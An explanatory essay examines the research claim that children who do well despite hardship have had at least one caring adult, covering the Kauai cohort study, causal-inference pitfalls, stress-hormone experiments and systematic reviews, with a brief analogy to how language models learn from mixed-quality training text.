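# One caring adult as a protective factor in childhood, and whether the finding carries over to AI training data

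## What the claim says and what would test it

Children who do well despite serious hardship have usually had at least one stable, caring adult in their lives, often a parent but sometimes a grandparent, teacher, neighbour or coach. Psychologists have made versions of this claim since the 1970s, when they began to ask why children from equally bad circumstances turned out so differently. The best-known early evidence came from the Hawaiian island of Kauai. *Supportive Relationships and Active Skill-Building Strengthen the Foundations of Resilience* (2015), by the National Scientific Council on the Developing Child, a group of scientists from several universities working through a centre at Harvard, calls this pattern the "single most common finding" of the research.

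The claim can mean four different things, and people slide easily from one to another:

- Common: most children who do well had such an adult.
- Necessary: no child does well without one.
- Sufficient: any child who has one will do well.
- Causal: the adult brings about some of the good outcome, so the same child would probably have done worse without that adult.

Most successful children could have had a caring adult even if such adults make no difference. Suppose 70% of the children in a poor district have an adult they trust, and the adult has no effect on how well they do. About 70% of the children who do well will still have had one. The figure means little unless we also know what share of the children who did badly had such an adult.

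One child who did well without a caring adult would refute the claim that such an adult is necessary. That child is hard to find in practice, because almost anyone whose life has gone well can look back and name an aunt or a coach. Few researchers would defend the claim that a caring adult is sufficient, which is refuted if even one child with a devoted grandmother does badly. The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child wrote that neither a child's own traits nor the social environment alone is likely to be enough for children under prolonged, severe stress.

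A cause doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient for its effect. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. A caring adult could likewise raise a child's chances of doing well. This is the reading that matters to anyone who wants to help, since paying for mentors makes sense only if having a mentor improves those chances. It is also the hardest to test. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe the same child growing up both with and without a caring adult, so researchers have to compare groups of children.

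### Adversity and doing well

Resilience means doing well, by some stated measure, after adversity that usually leads to worse outcomes. Some researchers use the word for a personality trait, and others for the process of adapting. Masten and Barnes (2018), in *Resilience in Children*, define it as the capacity of a system, such as a child or a family, to adapt to serious threats. They reject the idea that it is a trait because much of a child's capacity to cope depends on other people. Researchers can't observe that capacity directly, so they mostly infer it from how the child turns out.

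Many researchers measure adversity by counting adverse childhood experiences, or ACEs. The CDC guide *About Adverse Childhood Experiences* defines these as potentially traumatic events before the age of 18. *Defining and distinguishing early life stress, trauma, adversity, toxic and chronic stress* gives the usual list of ten: physical, emotional and sexual abuse; physical and emotional neglect; the parents' separation; domestic violence; and a household member with a mental illness, an addiction or a prison sentence. Researchers often alter the list to suit their sample. A person's ACE score is the number of items that apply to them.

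The score is easy to use but crude. Lacey, Howe and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Clustering of Adverse Childhood Experiences in the Avon Longitudinal Study* that using it assumes every adversity matters equally. In an example from *Childhood adversity and psychopathology*, someone who was four when a parent went to prison could get the same score as someone who was sexually abused at fifteen. Adversities also cluster, so a score of four may reflect four unrelated events or four linked problems in one household. In the sample from south-west England that Lacey and colleagues analysed, almost two thirds of the children whose parents had separated also had a mother with mental health problems.

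This matters for the claim about a caring adult because several items on the list concern adults. A child whose father drinks heavily is also less likely to have a reliable father. Two children with the same score may differ both in how bad things were and in who was left to look after them. A researcher who matches them on the score alone may attribute a better outcome to the caring adult when it was due to a milder childhood.

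"Doing well" is just as hard to define. A researcher may look for school success, good behaviour, friendships or the absence of a psychiatric diagnosis, and the choice changes who counts as resilient. In *Domain-specific and multidomain resilience among parentally bereaved youth*, Sandler, Cai and colleagues (2026) used ten measures to classify young people who had lost a parent. On the young people's own reports of depression, 83% counted as resilient, compared with 36% on unwanted, distressing thoughts about the death. The share doing well in all five areas of life studied was only 7% when child and caregiver had to agree, and 25% when either one's report was enough.

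Other researchers have defined doing well differently. *Resilience following childhood adversity* (Pasteuning, Gathier and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. One team required young adults with a history of maltreatment to show at least five of seven good outcomes, such as finishing high school and staying out of prison, and about 22% did. Another required maltreated children to score in the normal range for behaviour, social skills and thinking at both four and six years old, and 42% did. So we can't say what "most children who do well" have in common without first defining "doing well", since an adult might improve a child's mood but not her grades.

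### Buffering and general benefit

A protective factor, in the broad sense, is anything associated with better outcomes among children at risk, whether or not it causes them. A caring adult could have a general benefit, which is about the same size whatever the child has been through, or a buffering effect, which is larger for children who face more adversity. Masten and Barnes call the general kind "promotive" and keep the word "protective" for buffering. They add that some factors, such as good parenting, appear to work both ways.

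Researchers look for buffering with a test of interaction, which checks whether the link between having a caring adult and doing well differs in size between children with more adversity and children with less. The result depends on how they measure the size of the link. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for the share of children who do well.

| | No supportive adult | Supportive adult | Difference | Odds ratio |
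|---|---|---|---|---|
| High adversity | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 3 |
| Low adversity | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 3 |

In percentage points the adult looks like a buffer. Among high-adversity children, 25 more in every hundred do well; among the others, 15 more.

There is no buffering when the effect is measured in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. For high-adversity children, the odds of doing well are 1/3 (25 to 75) without an adult and 1 (50 to 50) with one. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, which is 3. For low-adversity children, the odds are 3 (75 to 25) without an adult and 9 (90 to 10) with one, so the ratio is also 3.

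The same figures support the opposite conclusion, that the adult helps low-adversity children more, if the benefit is measured as the relative drop in the share who do badly. That share falls from 75% to 50% among high-adversity children, a cut of one third, and from 25% to 10% among low-adversity children, a cut of 60%.

These calculations are all correct. Igelström and colleagues note that when two things both affect an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of the two usual scales, differences or ratios, so a claim of buffering is incomplete unless the researcher names the scale. Percentage points are more useful for deciding where to send a hundred mentors, because they show how many more children would do well if the adult really causes the gap, which is 25 in the high-adversity group and 15 in the other. Many researchers report odds ratios instead,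 because a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes produces them. The share of children who do well doubles in the high-adversity row and rises by a fifth in the other, so an odds ratio of 3 does not mean that three times as many children do well.

Detecting a difference between two effects requires many more children than detecting either effect alone, so a small study can easily miss real buffering.

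In this invented population, a quarter of the high-adversity children without a caring adult do well and half of those with one do not, so having a caring adult is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well. The percentages would be the same whether or not the adult caused the difference between the two groups.

### Why a link may not be a cause

Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a link between two others. Here, an obvious possible confounder is the child's temperament. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025) describe in *Annual Research Review* how irritable babies who are hard to soothe can wear their parents out and get less warmth. Temperament is partly genetic, and it affects how parents treat a child even when they share no genes with the child. An easy, likeable child may attract a teacher's attention but might also have done well without it.

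In a second invented example, 100 children with easy temperaments and 100 with difficult ones grow up in hard homes. Adults befriend 75 of the easy children and 25 of the difficult ones, but make no difference to any of them. Either way, 60% of the easy children and 20% of the difficult ones do well. Of the 100 children with an adult, 50 do well (45 easy, 5 difficult). Of the 100 without, 30 do well (15 easy, 15 difficult). A researcher who did not know the children's temperaments would find a gap of 20 percentage points and might credit the adults with all of it.

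Parents can also confound the link, since a calm mother may give her son both a warm home and genes that favour a calm disposition. The causation can also run the other way: a depressed twelve-year-old may push adults away, or may fail to think of anyone when an interviewer asks who would help. Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, such as temperament and poverty, by comparing similar children, but they can't adjust for factors they didn't measure, and poor measurements make the adjustment less accurate. In their review of research on early aggression and defiance, Hyde and colleagues conclude that genes account for some of the apparent effect of parenting but that parenting also has its own effect, so a confounded link may overstate an effect that is still real.

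Random assignment deals with all of these at once. If a coin toss decides which children get a mentor, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of easy and difficult children, and will be similar in every other trait, including those nobody measured. Masten and Barnes call the randomised trial the most powerful way to establish a cause when the factor is something people can change. But researchers can't randomly assign a child a devoted grandmother. A mentor who visits once a week for a year provides less than the adult in the original claim, and some pairs never get on. Researchers usually compare all the children assigned a mentor with all those who weren't, whether or not the pair ever met. That comparison measures the effect of being offered a mentor, which can be much smaller than the effect of a relationship that works.

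Where a trial is impossible, researchers can compare twins. Identical twins share their genes and, usually, their home. If the twin who got more warmth from the mother later does better, neither inherited temperament nor family income can explain the gap. Fraternal twins share the home but only about half of the genetic variation. The comparison cannot rule out anything that differs between the two, such as an illness, or earlier bad behaviour that led the mother to show one twin less warmth.

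Twin comparisons can also hide a real effect, so a link that shrinks among twins may point to confounding or just to a poor questionnaire. Twins tend to get similar amounts of support, so much of the small difference between their questionnaire scores may be noise. Let r be the questionnaire's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and c the correlation between the twins' scores. In the simplest case, where the outcome rises in a straight line with support, the twin comparison recovers a fraction (r − c)/(1 − c) of the true effect. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.6, it recovers half the effect, while a comparison of unrelated children would recover 0.8 of it. If r drops to 0.6 and c stays the same, the twin estimate drops to zero. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* (Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues, 2024) reports this result in simulated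 data with a true effect and no confounding.

### A little good guidance against a lot of bad

The claim about one adult raises the broader question of whether a small amount of good guidance can outweigh a larger amount of bad influence. This question applies to a child in a violent home and also to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which learns from text of very mixed quality.

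One caring adult can account for a large or small share of a child's experience. A grandmother who raises a boy from birth supplies much of what he sees and hears, even in a bad neighborhood, while a teacher who sees him for two hours a week supplies very little. Evidence that the grandmother helps would not show that two hours a week with the teacher can do the same.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model makes these predictions across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more likely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with the good and bad habits of the people who wrote the text. In fine-tuning, its developers train it further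 on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with honest and helpful answers, to shape how it behaves. They call a model aligned if it reliably acts as people intend and keeps to the standards of conduct they have set, including in situations the training examples did not cover.

Researchers can train two identical copies of a model on texts that differ only in the share of good guidance, a comparison nobody can run with children. Two children would differ in temperament and history, but the copies start out the same, so any difference in their behaviour beyond the normal variation between training runs must come from the texts.

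## Kauai: the high-risk children who did well

In 1955 a team of paediatricians, psychologists, psychiatrists, and public health and social workers began to follow all 698 babies born that year on Kauai. Over half of the children grew up in poverty, mostly in families of Japanese, Filipino or Hawaiian descent whose fathers worked on the sugar and pineapple plantations. The team collected data around birth and at ages 1, 2, 10, 18 and 32, and later at 40. *Risk, resilience, and recovery* (Werner, 1993) summarises the results up to age 32. Emmy Werner, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, also wrote several books on the study with Ruth Smith, a clinical psychologist on Kauai.

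The study's original aims were to record how every pregnancy on the island turned out and how birth complications and bad homes affected children in the long run, not to study caring adults. Because of those aims, the team enrolled the children before anyone knew which of them would do well, and so could observe mothers with their babies without being swayed by what happened later. Most early work lacked this strength.

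Werner and her colleagues classed 201 of the children, about a third of the survivors, as high-risk. These children were born into poverty, had moderate to severe complications around birth, and lived with constant family conflict or a parent's alcoholism or mental illness. Two thirds developed serious learning or behaviour problems by age 10, or had a mental health problem, a delinquency record or a teenage pregnancy by 18.

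The other 72 are the resilient children of the Kauai study. None had developed a serious learning or behaviour problem at any point up to 18. Judging from interviews in their last year of high school and from community records, they had also done well at school and managed their home and social lives. This is a fairly strict standard, since a serious behaviour problem at 13 could disqualify a child who was doing well by 18.

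### The adults in their lives

Werner writes that all of the resilient children had at least one person who accepted them unconditionally, whatever their temperament, looks or intelligence. Most formed this bond early, with a parent, grandparent, aunt or uncle. She thought the important thing was that the child felt special to that person. She also reports that all of them had the chance in infancy to bond closely with at least one caregiver who gave them plenty of positive attention, and that few were separated from their main caregiver for long in the first year. *Resilience and Recovery*, Werner's 2005 article following the children to age 40, describes this caregiver as competent, emotionally stable and sensitive to the child's needs.

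Some of this care came from grandparents, older siblings and regular babysitters. So the "one caring adult" on Kauai might be the child's own mother, or a sister who was not yet an adult. People who cite the study in support of mentoring usually mean someone like a teacher or coach, but Werner makes a weaker claim about such adults. Many of the resilient children, though not all, had a favourite teacher who became a role model, friend and confidant. Others got support from a youth leader, a minister or a church group.

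Werner suggests some ways these people helped. When a psychotic or alcoholic parent was hospitalized, a grandparent or older sibling could keep the household going, so the child always had the same person to rely on. Children of chronically ill parents could also get away from the trouble at home by spending time with adults elsewhere. These are plausible explanations for particular families, but the team could not test them.

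### The other 129 children

To learn whether a caring adult made a difference, we need to know how many of the 129 high-risk children who did badly also had one. The table shows how the answer changes with that number. The figures in its first column are invented, and it assumes Werner is right that all 72 resilient children had such an adult.

| Of the other 129, number with a caring adult | All high-risk children with one | Share of these who did well |
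|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 78% |
| 60 | 132 | 55% |
| 100 | 172 | 42% |
| 129 | 201 | 36% |

If only 20 of the 129 children who got into serious trouble had a caring adult, a high-risk child with one had a better than three in four chance of doing well. If 100 did, most children with a caring adult still got into serious trouble. In the last row, having a caring adult doesn't help predict who did well, because every child had one, and 36% is the share of the whole group who did well.

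Neither of Werner's two articles gives the figure. She refers readers to *Vulnerable but Invincible*, her earlier book with Smith, for the comparison between the resilient children and their high-risk peers.

Even without the figure, it would be informative if exactly all 72 children who did well had a caring adult. Suppose seven of the 201 high-risk children had no caring adult. If having one were unrelated to doing well, the chance that all seven would be among the other 129 is only about 4%. So there was very probably some kind of link, unless nearly every high-risk child had a caring adult.

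But this calculation assumes the team judged both groups by the same standard. Werner doesn't explain in either article how anyone measured unconditional acceptance, or whether those who judged it already knew how the child had turned out. A confident 18-year-old might tell an interviewer that her grandmother accepted her unconditionally, while a boy with three arrests might say that an equally devoted grandmother nagged him.

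Studying only people who did well biases a sample, and researchers had earlier made the opposite mistake by starting from people who had done badly. Werner discussed this with Ferguson (2000) in *SRCD Oral History Interview*, recorded for the Society for Research in Child Development. Researchers had noticed that many people with reading disorders were born prematurely and concluded that premature birth predicts reading disorders, without counting the premature babies who learned to read well. Ferguson remarked that a sample defined by its casualties will always be biased, and Werner agreed.

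Two other comparisons within the study do include children who did badly. Werner and Johnson (2004), in *Role of Caring Adults in the Lives of Children of Alcoholics*, looked at 65 people from the Kauai study who had grown up with an alcoholic parent. Those who were coping well in their early thirties had relied on significantly more sources of support in childhood and youth than those with serious problems. The two groups did not differ significantly in social class, so class is unlikely to explain the gap. This is better evidence of a link than the statement about the 72, but it compares having more supporters with having fewer, which is different from comparing one supporter with none.

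The second comparison involves the 103 young people in the cohort, high-risk or not, who had a delinquency record. Most committed no crimes as adults. Werner reports that only one in four of those who stayed out of trouble came from a home where a parent had been absent for long periods, compared with five in six of those who committed adult crimes. Parents, grandparents and aunts had also been more active in helping those who stayed out of trouble to reform.

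That is a large gap, but the two groups differed in other ways too. A small group committed most of the adult crimes. They had averaged four or more arrests as juveniles, and their parents and teachers had already found them troublesome at 10. An aunt may find it easier to stand by a boy with one arrest than a boy with five. According to a UC Davis press notice about the follow-up to age 40, the delinquents who did not become adult criminals also had higher intelligence and had been better at looking after themselves as small children.

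### Did care produce competence, or attract it?

Werner tried to work out the order of events with a path analysis, which is a set of linked regressions. The researcher draws arrows from earlier measures to later ones and estimates the strength of each arrow after allowing for the others that point to the same outcome. Many of the measures combine several observations into one score. Werner found these links among the high-risk children:

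1. Active, sociable babies who ate and slept without much trouble got warmer responses from their mothers at age 1, and from other caregivers by age 2, than shy or difficult babies did. By middle childhood they also had a wider circle of caring adults.
2. Children whose parents had responded warmly to them were more independent and socially mature at 2, and did better at school at 10.
3. Children who did well at school at 10 attracted more help in their teens from teachers, friends and family. Difficult babies tended to have behaviour problems at 10, and children with those problems found less emotional support as teenagers.
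4. Doing well at school at 10 also went with self-efficacy at 18, meaning self-esteem and a belief that one's own actions affect what happens.
5. Men with more self-efficacy at 18 were less distressed at 32. Women with more of it had more sources of emotional support at that age, including a husband or partner.

So help came before competence at some ages and after it at others. A warm mother may have helped her son do well at school, and his success there may then have attracted a teacher's interest. A researcher who looked only at the teenage years would find that well-supported teenagers did better, and might credit the teacher with success that was already visible at age 10.

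Support in the childhood home had only a modest link with how people fared as adults. Their own competence, self-esteem, self-efficacy and temperament had a stronger direct effect. In a path analysis, a direct effect is only the part of the link that doesn't pass through the other measures in the model, so these results don't necessarily mean that a caring adult mattered less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rise of one standard deviation in early care goes with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in competence at age 10, and that a rise of one standard deviation in competence goes with a rise of 0.5 in adult success. Early care then adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to adult success through competence. If its direct effect is 0.1, its total effect is 0.3, and the direct figure leaves out two thirds of that. If a grandmother taught a girl to read and to trust her own judgement, most of the grandmother's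 influence would appear in this analysis as the girl's own competence.

That reading depends on early care having produced some of the competence. The baby's temperament could have produced both the care and the competence, and the team could only partly separate the effects of temperament from those of care. At age 1, caregivers described the babies as cuddly or easy to deal with, and a warm mother may describe an ordinary baby as easy. Paediatricians and psychologists examined the children independently at 20 months and also found the resilient ones more sociable and alert, but by then the children's care could have influenced how they behaved.

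Better-educated parents responded more warmly to their babies and gave more emotional support later, even when the family was poor. Their children were also healthier, missed less school and read better. Some of the apparent benefit of a warm parent may therefore come from the parent's education, or from the genes that parent and child share.

### Children who find their own adults

In the 2005 article, Werner writes that the resilient children seemed especially good at "recruiting" substitute parents. She relates this to a theory by the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney about how people come to live in surroundings that suit them. A cheerful child unintentionally evokes friendly behaviour from others, and as children grow up they can also choose their company and later their town. Werner found that children evoked different responses from others at every age, while active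 choice became more important in youth and early adulthood. Many of the resilient children left home and the island after high school for places they liked better.

A more sociable child would probably find more sources of support, so the number of supportive adults is a poor measure of how lucky a child was. Werner and Johnson's result for the children of alcoholics is open to this doubt, because they counted the sources of support that people had relied on.

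A child who attracts a caring adult can still benefit from that adult. But a withdrawn or hostile child who is given a caring adult, rather than attracting one, might benefit less or be harder to help. Werner similarly warned that programmes for children at risk would affect children differently, depending on their dispositions and abilities.

She also found that outside support predicted adult success better for men, while personal qualities predicted it better for women. For high-risk boys, the predictors included the mother's warmth at age 2, the family's emotional support between ages 2 and 10, the number of adults outside the household the boy liked to spend time with, and having a teacher as a mentor in late adolescence. For girls, they included a sociable temperament in infancy, problem-solving skills at age 10, and self-esteem and realistic plans at age 18. Girls also did better if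 their mother had finished high school and held a steady job, so an adult's example seems to have mattered to them too.

I would not lean heavily on this.

 Splitting 201 children by sex leaves roughly a hundred of each, and Werner's article does not give the size of the differences.

### The same people at 32 and 40

The team traced 88% of the resilient group at age 32. All but two, both children of depressed mothers, had done better in education and work than their high-risk peers, and as well as people from secure and more affluent homes. Werner reports that at 40 none of them was unemployed, in trouble with the law or dependent on social services.

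At 32, however, 55% of the resilient men and 41% of the resilient women had stress-related health problems such as migraines and backaches. Werner links these to the strain of building new relationships while keeping a distance from parents and siblings whose problems threatened to overwhelm them. Some of the men were reluctant to commit to a partner, and some of the group seemed aloof. She gives no comparable health figures for the rest of the cohort at 32, so we can't tell whether these rates were unusually high. At 40, the resilient group had significantly lower rates of chronic health problems than others of the same sex.

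Most of the troubled teenagers had also recovered by 40. Many had gone to community college, joined the armed forces, found a religious community or married a stable partner. The share of high-risk children who "did well" is therefore much larger at 40 than at 18, and any figure for how many of them had a caring adult would also depend on the age used. Werner found that the people who turned their lives around had had more positive interactions with caregivers in early childhood than those who did not. They were also more sociable and had better reading and problem-solving skills, so the same question about temperament applies here.

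### One factor among many

In *Vulnerable but Invincible*, Werner and Smith reported that a good relationship with a parent in the second year, and the number of people a child could turn to for emotional support, separated good outcomes from bad only among children who were poor or had lived through many stressful events. This is consistent with a buffering effect, in which such relationships matter more to children in hardship than to other children, but it doesn't establish one, because a link can be significant in one group and not in another without the two links differing. Few of the secure middle-class children did badly, so it is hard to find anything that predicts their outcomes.

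The larger obstacle is that the protective factors occurred together. Werner lists an easy temperament, making good use of one's abilities, competent parents, supportive adults outside the home, and new opportunities at turning points such as leaving school. Most of the resilient children also came from families with four or fewer children, spaced at least two years apart, where a parent had more attention to give. Reading ability at about age 10 was among the best predictors of adult success.

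Eight of these factors are temperament, reading, family size, spacing between siblings, a parent's education, an early bond, a supportive teacher and regular household chores. If each is treated as yes or no, they can combine in 256 ways, but there were only 201 high-risk children. The team could not have found enough children who differed only in whether they had an early bond and were alike in the other seven factors. A regression can still estimate the effect of an early bond, but only by assuming that each factor has much the same effect whatever the others are.

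Short accounts of the study tend to leave this out. *How Children Beat the Odds*, a UC Davis notice about Werner and Smith's 1992 book, stated that one competent person who accepted the child unconditionally "can make a critical difference". UC Davis's notice about the follow-up to age 40 quoted Werner as saying that the chain of protective factors "had many links".

Werner called for twin and adoption studies to examine the role of genes. She also pointed out that the resilient children had got their help informally, from relatives and neighbours, rather than through a programme designed to provide it.

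## Harvard's 2015 statement and the reviews of the evidence

In 1979 Michael Rutter, a British child psychiatrist, reported that children in very quarrelsome homes had a lower rate of conduct problems if they got on well with one parent. Some of the children with a good relationship still had problems. By 1987 he was warning his colleagues against just listing protective factors. He wanted them to work out how a factor protected a child, and in what circumstances.

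In the 1980s, the American psychologist Norman Garmezy sorted protective factors into three groups: the child's disposition, a warm and close family, and support from outside the family. Masten, in *Ordinary Magic* (2001), found the same few factors across studies of very different hardships: ties to competent and caring adults in the family and community, thinking skills and self-control, a positive view of oneself, and the motivation to be effective. She called them correlates of doing well and did not rank them.

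Masten was also cautious about buffering. Researchers had seldom found significant interactions, and the best evidence for one concerned intelligence, which seemed to keep children in very bad circumstances out of trouble. Good parenting also appeared to protect against antisocial behaviour, but she noted that shared genes might be involved. The strongest evidence she cited was a randomised trial with divorcing families, in which a programme improved parenting and the children seemed to do better as a result. However, the researchers helped a parent the child already had rather than supplying a new adult.

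She pointed out that children with competent parents go through fewer bad events, perhaps because their parents prevent some of them. Most studies would miss this benefit, because studying only children with a lot of adversity leaves out those whose parents kept them safe.

In a 2006 review of five decades of research, the psychologist Suniya Luthar concluded that resilience depends above all on relationships.

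### Three wordings of one claim

The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child also put relationships first in its 2015 working paper. It named poverty, a parent's addiction or mental illness, war, violence and neglect, and wrote that the most common finding across all of these is that children who end up doing well have had "at least one stable and ..." with a supportive parent, caregiver or other adult. The Council gave no reference for that statement. For its list of protective factors later in the paper, it cited a 2012 chapter by Masten, among other work.

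A link with a caring adult would be the "most common finding" if more studies had reported it than any other link, even if it was weak in every study.

Harvard's own news item, *The Science of Resilience* (Walsh, 2015), made the much stronger claim that "Every child who winds up doing well" has had such a relationship, which makes the adult necessary. The web page on which the National Scientific Council on the Developing Child published the paper has a third version: "Science shows" that children who do well despite serious hardship have had such a relationship. A reader could take this sentence to mean "most" or "every", since people accept general statements such as "dogs have four legs" although some dogs have three.

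The working paper does not support the word "every". The Council cautioned that neither a child's traits nor the surroundings alone are likely to be enough, and it listed three things besides supportive relationships that help: a sense of control over one's life, skills such as planning and self-control, and a faith or cultural tradition. It added that children rarely come through genocide or famine unharmed, whatever relationships they have. But it also called a supportive relationship and chances to learn coping skills "essential building blocks", which is closer to what Walsh wrote.

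The kind of adult described has also changed as the finding has been retold. *Ordinary Magic* refers to caring adults in the family and community. *The Role of Informal Mentors in Promoting Resilience of Latino/a Late Adolescents* (2026) attributes to Werner a finding about bonds with caregivers outside the immediate family, such as neighbours, relatives and teachers, but she had also counted parents.

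### How an adult might help

The Council thinks a caring adult helps partly by teaching. Over the years the adult helps the child learn to plan, control impulses and adapt to change. The adult also calms the child's stress response, and the Council's account of this starts with what it calls "serve and return". A baby babbles, points or cries, the adult responds with a word or a hug, and the baby responds in turn. The account then runs as follows:

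1. If these exchanges are missing or keep breaking down, the child's body reacts as it would to a serious threat.
2. A short reaction is useful. A very strong or long one strains the developing brain, the heart and blood vessels, the immune system and the metabolism. The Council calls this toxic stress.
3. If a caring adult provides or restores the exchanges, the stress response returns to its normal level and the child can learn to cope. The same hardship then causes only "tolerable stress".

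Whether stress is toxic or tolerable depends on the event, the child's reaction and who is there to help. A father's imprisonment could cause toxic stress in one child and tolerable stress in another. This makes the terms hard to use in research. If we call a child's stress tolerable because she turned out well, we can't then use that label to explain why she turned out well.

The Council also compares development to a balance scale or seesaw. Bad experiences weigh down one end and good ones the other. The fulcrum stands for the child's temperament and abilities, so its starting point differs from child to child. Experience and new skills can move it, though less easily as the child gets older.

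On a real seesaw, the pull on each side is the weight multiplied by its distance from the fulcrum. If a four-metre plank has its fulcrum in the middle, with 20 kilograms of good experience at one end and 30 kilograms of bad at the other, it tips towards the bad side by 60 to 40. If the fulcrum is moved half a metre towards the bad end, the plank tips towards the good side, by 20 × 2.5 = 50 to 30 × 1.5 = 45. The fulcrum's position represents the child's temperament and skills, so a smaller amount of good can outweigh a larger amount of bad only if these favour it. A grandmother who teaches a girl to keep her temper adds weight to the good side and also moves the fulcrum towards the bad end.

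But nobody has a unit for these weights. Unless researchers measure the weights and the fulcrum before they know how a child turned out, the picture fits any result. If a boy with a devoted grandmother does badly, we can always say his load was too heavy or his fulcrum was in the wrong place.

The seesaw and the stress account also lead to different predictions. On the seesaw, the grandmother adds the same weight however much hardship is on the other end, so her help is a general benefit. If she helps by calming a stress response, she should help more when there is more stress to calm, which is buffering.

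Some children may also gain more than others. The Council describes a study in which children with strong bodily reactions to stress had more behaviour problems than their peers when there was a lot of conflict at home, and fewer when there was little. So even if a caring adult helps children on average, some could benefit greatly and others hardly at all.

### Experiments on stress hormones

Researchers can test the calming effect directly, because they can decide who keeps a child company during a stressful task. In the standard task, the Trier Social Stress Test, the child has a few minutes to prepare a speech and then gives it to strangers. Researchers usually measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in the child's saliva. *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence* (2025) explains that a companion counts as a buffer if the child's cortisol rises less,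 or returns to normal faster, than it does with no help or a stranger's help.

Hostinar, Johnson and Gunnar gave a version of this test to 80 children aged about 9 to 11, in *Early social deprivation and the social buffering of cortisol* (2015). Half had grown up with their birth families. The other half had left orphanages abroad for adoptive families by the age of five, on average more than seven years before the test. Each child prepared the speech for five minutes with either a parent or a stranger, assigned at random. Among the children raised by their birth families, those with a parent had a smaller cortisol response than those with a stranger. Having a parent there made no such difference for the adopted children.

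Because the children were randomly assigned to have a parent present, neither temperament nor genes can explain the result for those raised by their birth families. The result for the adopted children suggests that a parent's presence may work only if the child learned early to be comforted by a caregiver. The quality of the parent's support may also matter. *Parental emotional support and social buffering* describes a similar test of 159 young people, 78 of whom had lived in institutions. Among those 78, parents lowered the cortisol response only if they gave a high level of emotional support.

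The effect fades in adolescence. In *The roles of puberty and age in explaining the diminished effectiveness*, Doom, Hostinar and colleagues tested 75 young people between about 11½ and 14½ to find out whether age or puberty was responsible. According to *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* (2023), a parent's help with the speech reduces or removes the cortisol response in childhood, but stops working as puberty progresses. A best friend's help doesn't work either. Nobody yet knows whether teenagers still benefit from a parent's presence when the threat is physical, such as surgery.

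These experiments are the best evidence that an adult can change how a child's body reacts to stress. But they measure only cortisol, over an hour or two, and nobody has shown that a smaller rise in that time leads to a better life at 30. They are also weak evidence for mentoring. The adult who helped was the child's own parent, and the comparison was a supportive stranger, which is what a mentor is at first. Many mentors also work with teenagers, and by that age even a parent's help no longer lowers cortisol in this test. A mentor could still help a 15-year-old in other ways, such as keeping her in school.

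### What the systematic reviews found

We need to look at the studies together to check whether a caring adult is the most common finding. In a systematic review, researchers search databases by fixed rules and include every study that meets their criteria, which makes it harder to pick only the studies they agree with.

Fritz, de Graaff and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Amenable Resilience Factors*, screened nearly 2,000 records on childhood adversity and later mental health. They included 22 studies, which examined 42 factors. At least one study found evidence for 13 of the 25 factors to do with the young person, such as self-esteem, and for 6 of the 12 to do with the family. Of the five factors to do with friends, school and the community, the studies found evidence only for general social support.

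Eleven of the 22 studies examined family factors, such as parents' warmth or help from relatives. Seven found evidence that at least one of these factors was protective. The largest study in the review, of 6,780 young people in Canada, did not. It found that a mother's support did not weaken the link between sexual abuse and mental health problems.

Only one study in the review tested support from adults at school. It followed 332 young people in Israel who had lived through rocket attacks. Support from their immediate family weakened the link between the attacks and both depression and serious violence, though not anxiety. Support from school staff weakened none of these links. One study can't settle whether teachers help, but the review contains no evidence that they do, and they are among the adults the Council had in mind.

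Fritz and colleagues reported that only two of their factors, positive parenting and support from the immediate family, were significant in more than one study. This favours the claim, since both factors are family relationships. But significance in two studies is a lenient standard, and one of the two studies on positive parenting found just one significant buffering effect out of the 12 it tested. If parenting had no buffering effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result in 12 would still be 46%.

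The review accepted evidence of either buffering or mediation. In mediation, hardship harms the child through its effect on the protective factor. One mediation study found that fathers' drinking problems were associated with less closeness in the family, which was in turn associated with more rule-breaking by the children. Drinking may therefore do some of its harm by making families less close. This does not show buffering, which would mean that a close family helps the child of an alcoholic more than it helps other children.

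Fritz and colleagues would not have included a study that found only a general benefit. For example, they would not have counted a mother's support as a resilience factor if it helped abused children and other children equally. So some of the factors they list as unsupported may still help children a lot.

#### Victimised children

*A Systematic Review of Resilience Factors for Psychosocial Outcomes* (Latham, Newbury and Fisher, 2021) covered 26 studies of people aged 18 to 25 who had suffered abuse, neglect, domestic violence or bullying as children. Half of the studies took all their measurements at one time, and the typical study scored 4 on a quality scale of 0 to 11. Too few studies were similar enough for the reviewers to say which factors were consistently linked with any outcome.

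Roughly eight of the 26 examined support from, or closeness to, parents or other adults, and most of these reported some benefit. Young people with more support from adults went further in education, whether or not they had been maltreated. Maltreated children whose fathers were more involved were less violent later, but still more violent than children who had not been maltreated.

In two studies, family support or closeness was associated with more partner violence for some people. Women who felt supported by their families were less likely to be abused by a partner if they had suffered a little maltreatment, but more likely if they had suffered a lot. Young people whose parents had been violent to each other were more likely to be in a mutually violent relationship if they felt closer to their mothers. Both studies took their measurements at one time, so we can't tell what caused what.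 Still, the results would make sense if "family" includes the people who did the harm, or if a child learns from a parent she loves that couples hit each other.

#### Outcomes in adulthood

*Protective factors for psychosocial outcomes following cumulative childhood adversity* (Buchanan, Walker and colleagues, 2023) reviews 28 studies that followed people into adulthood. Seven were about social support, eight about education and eight about personality. It concludes that social support protects mental health after childhood adversity.

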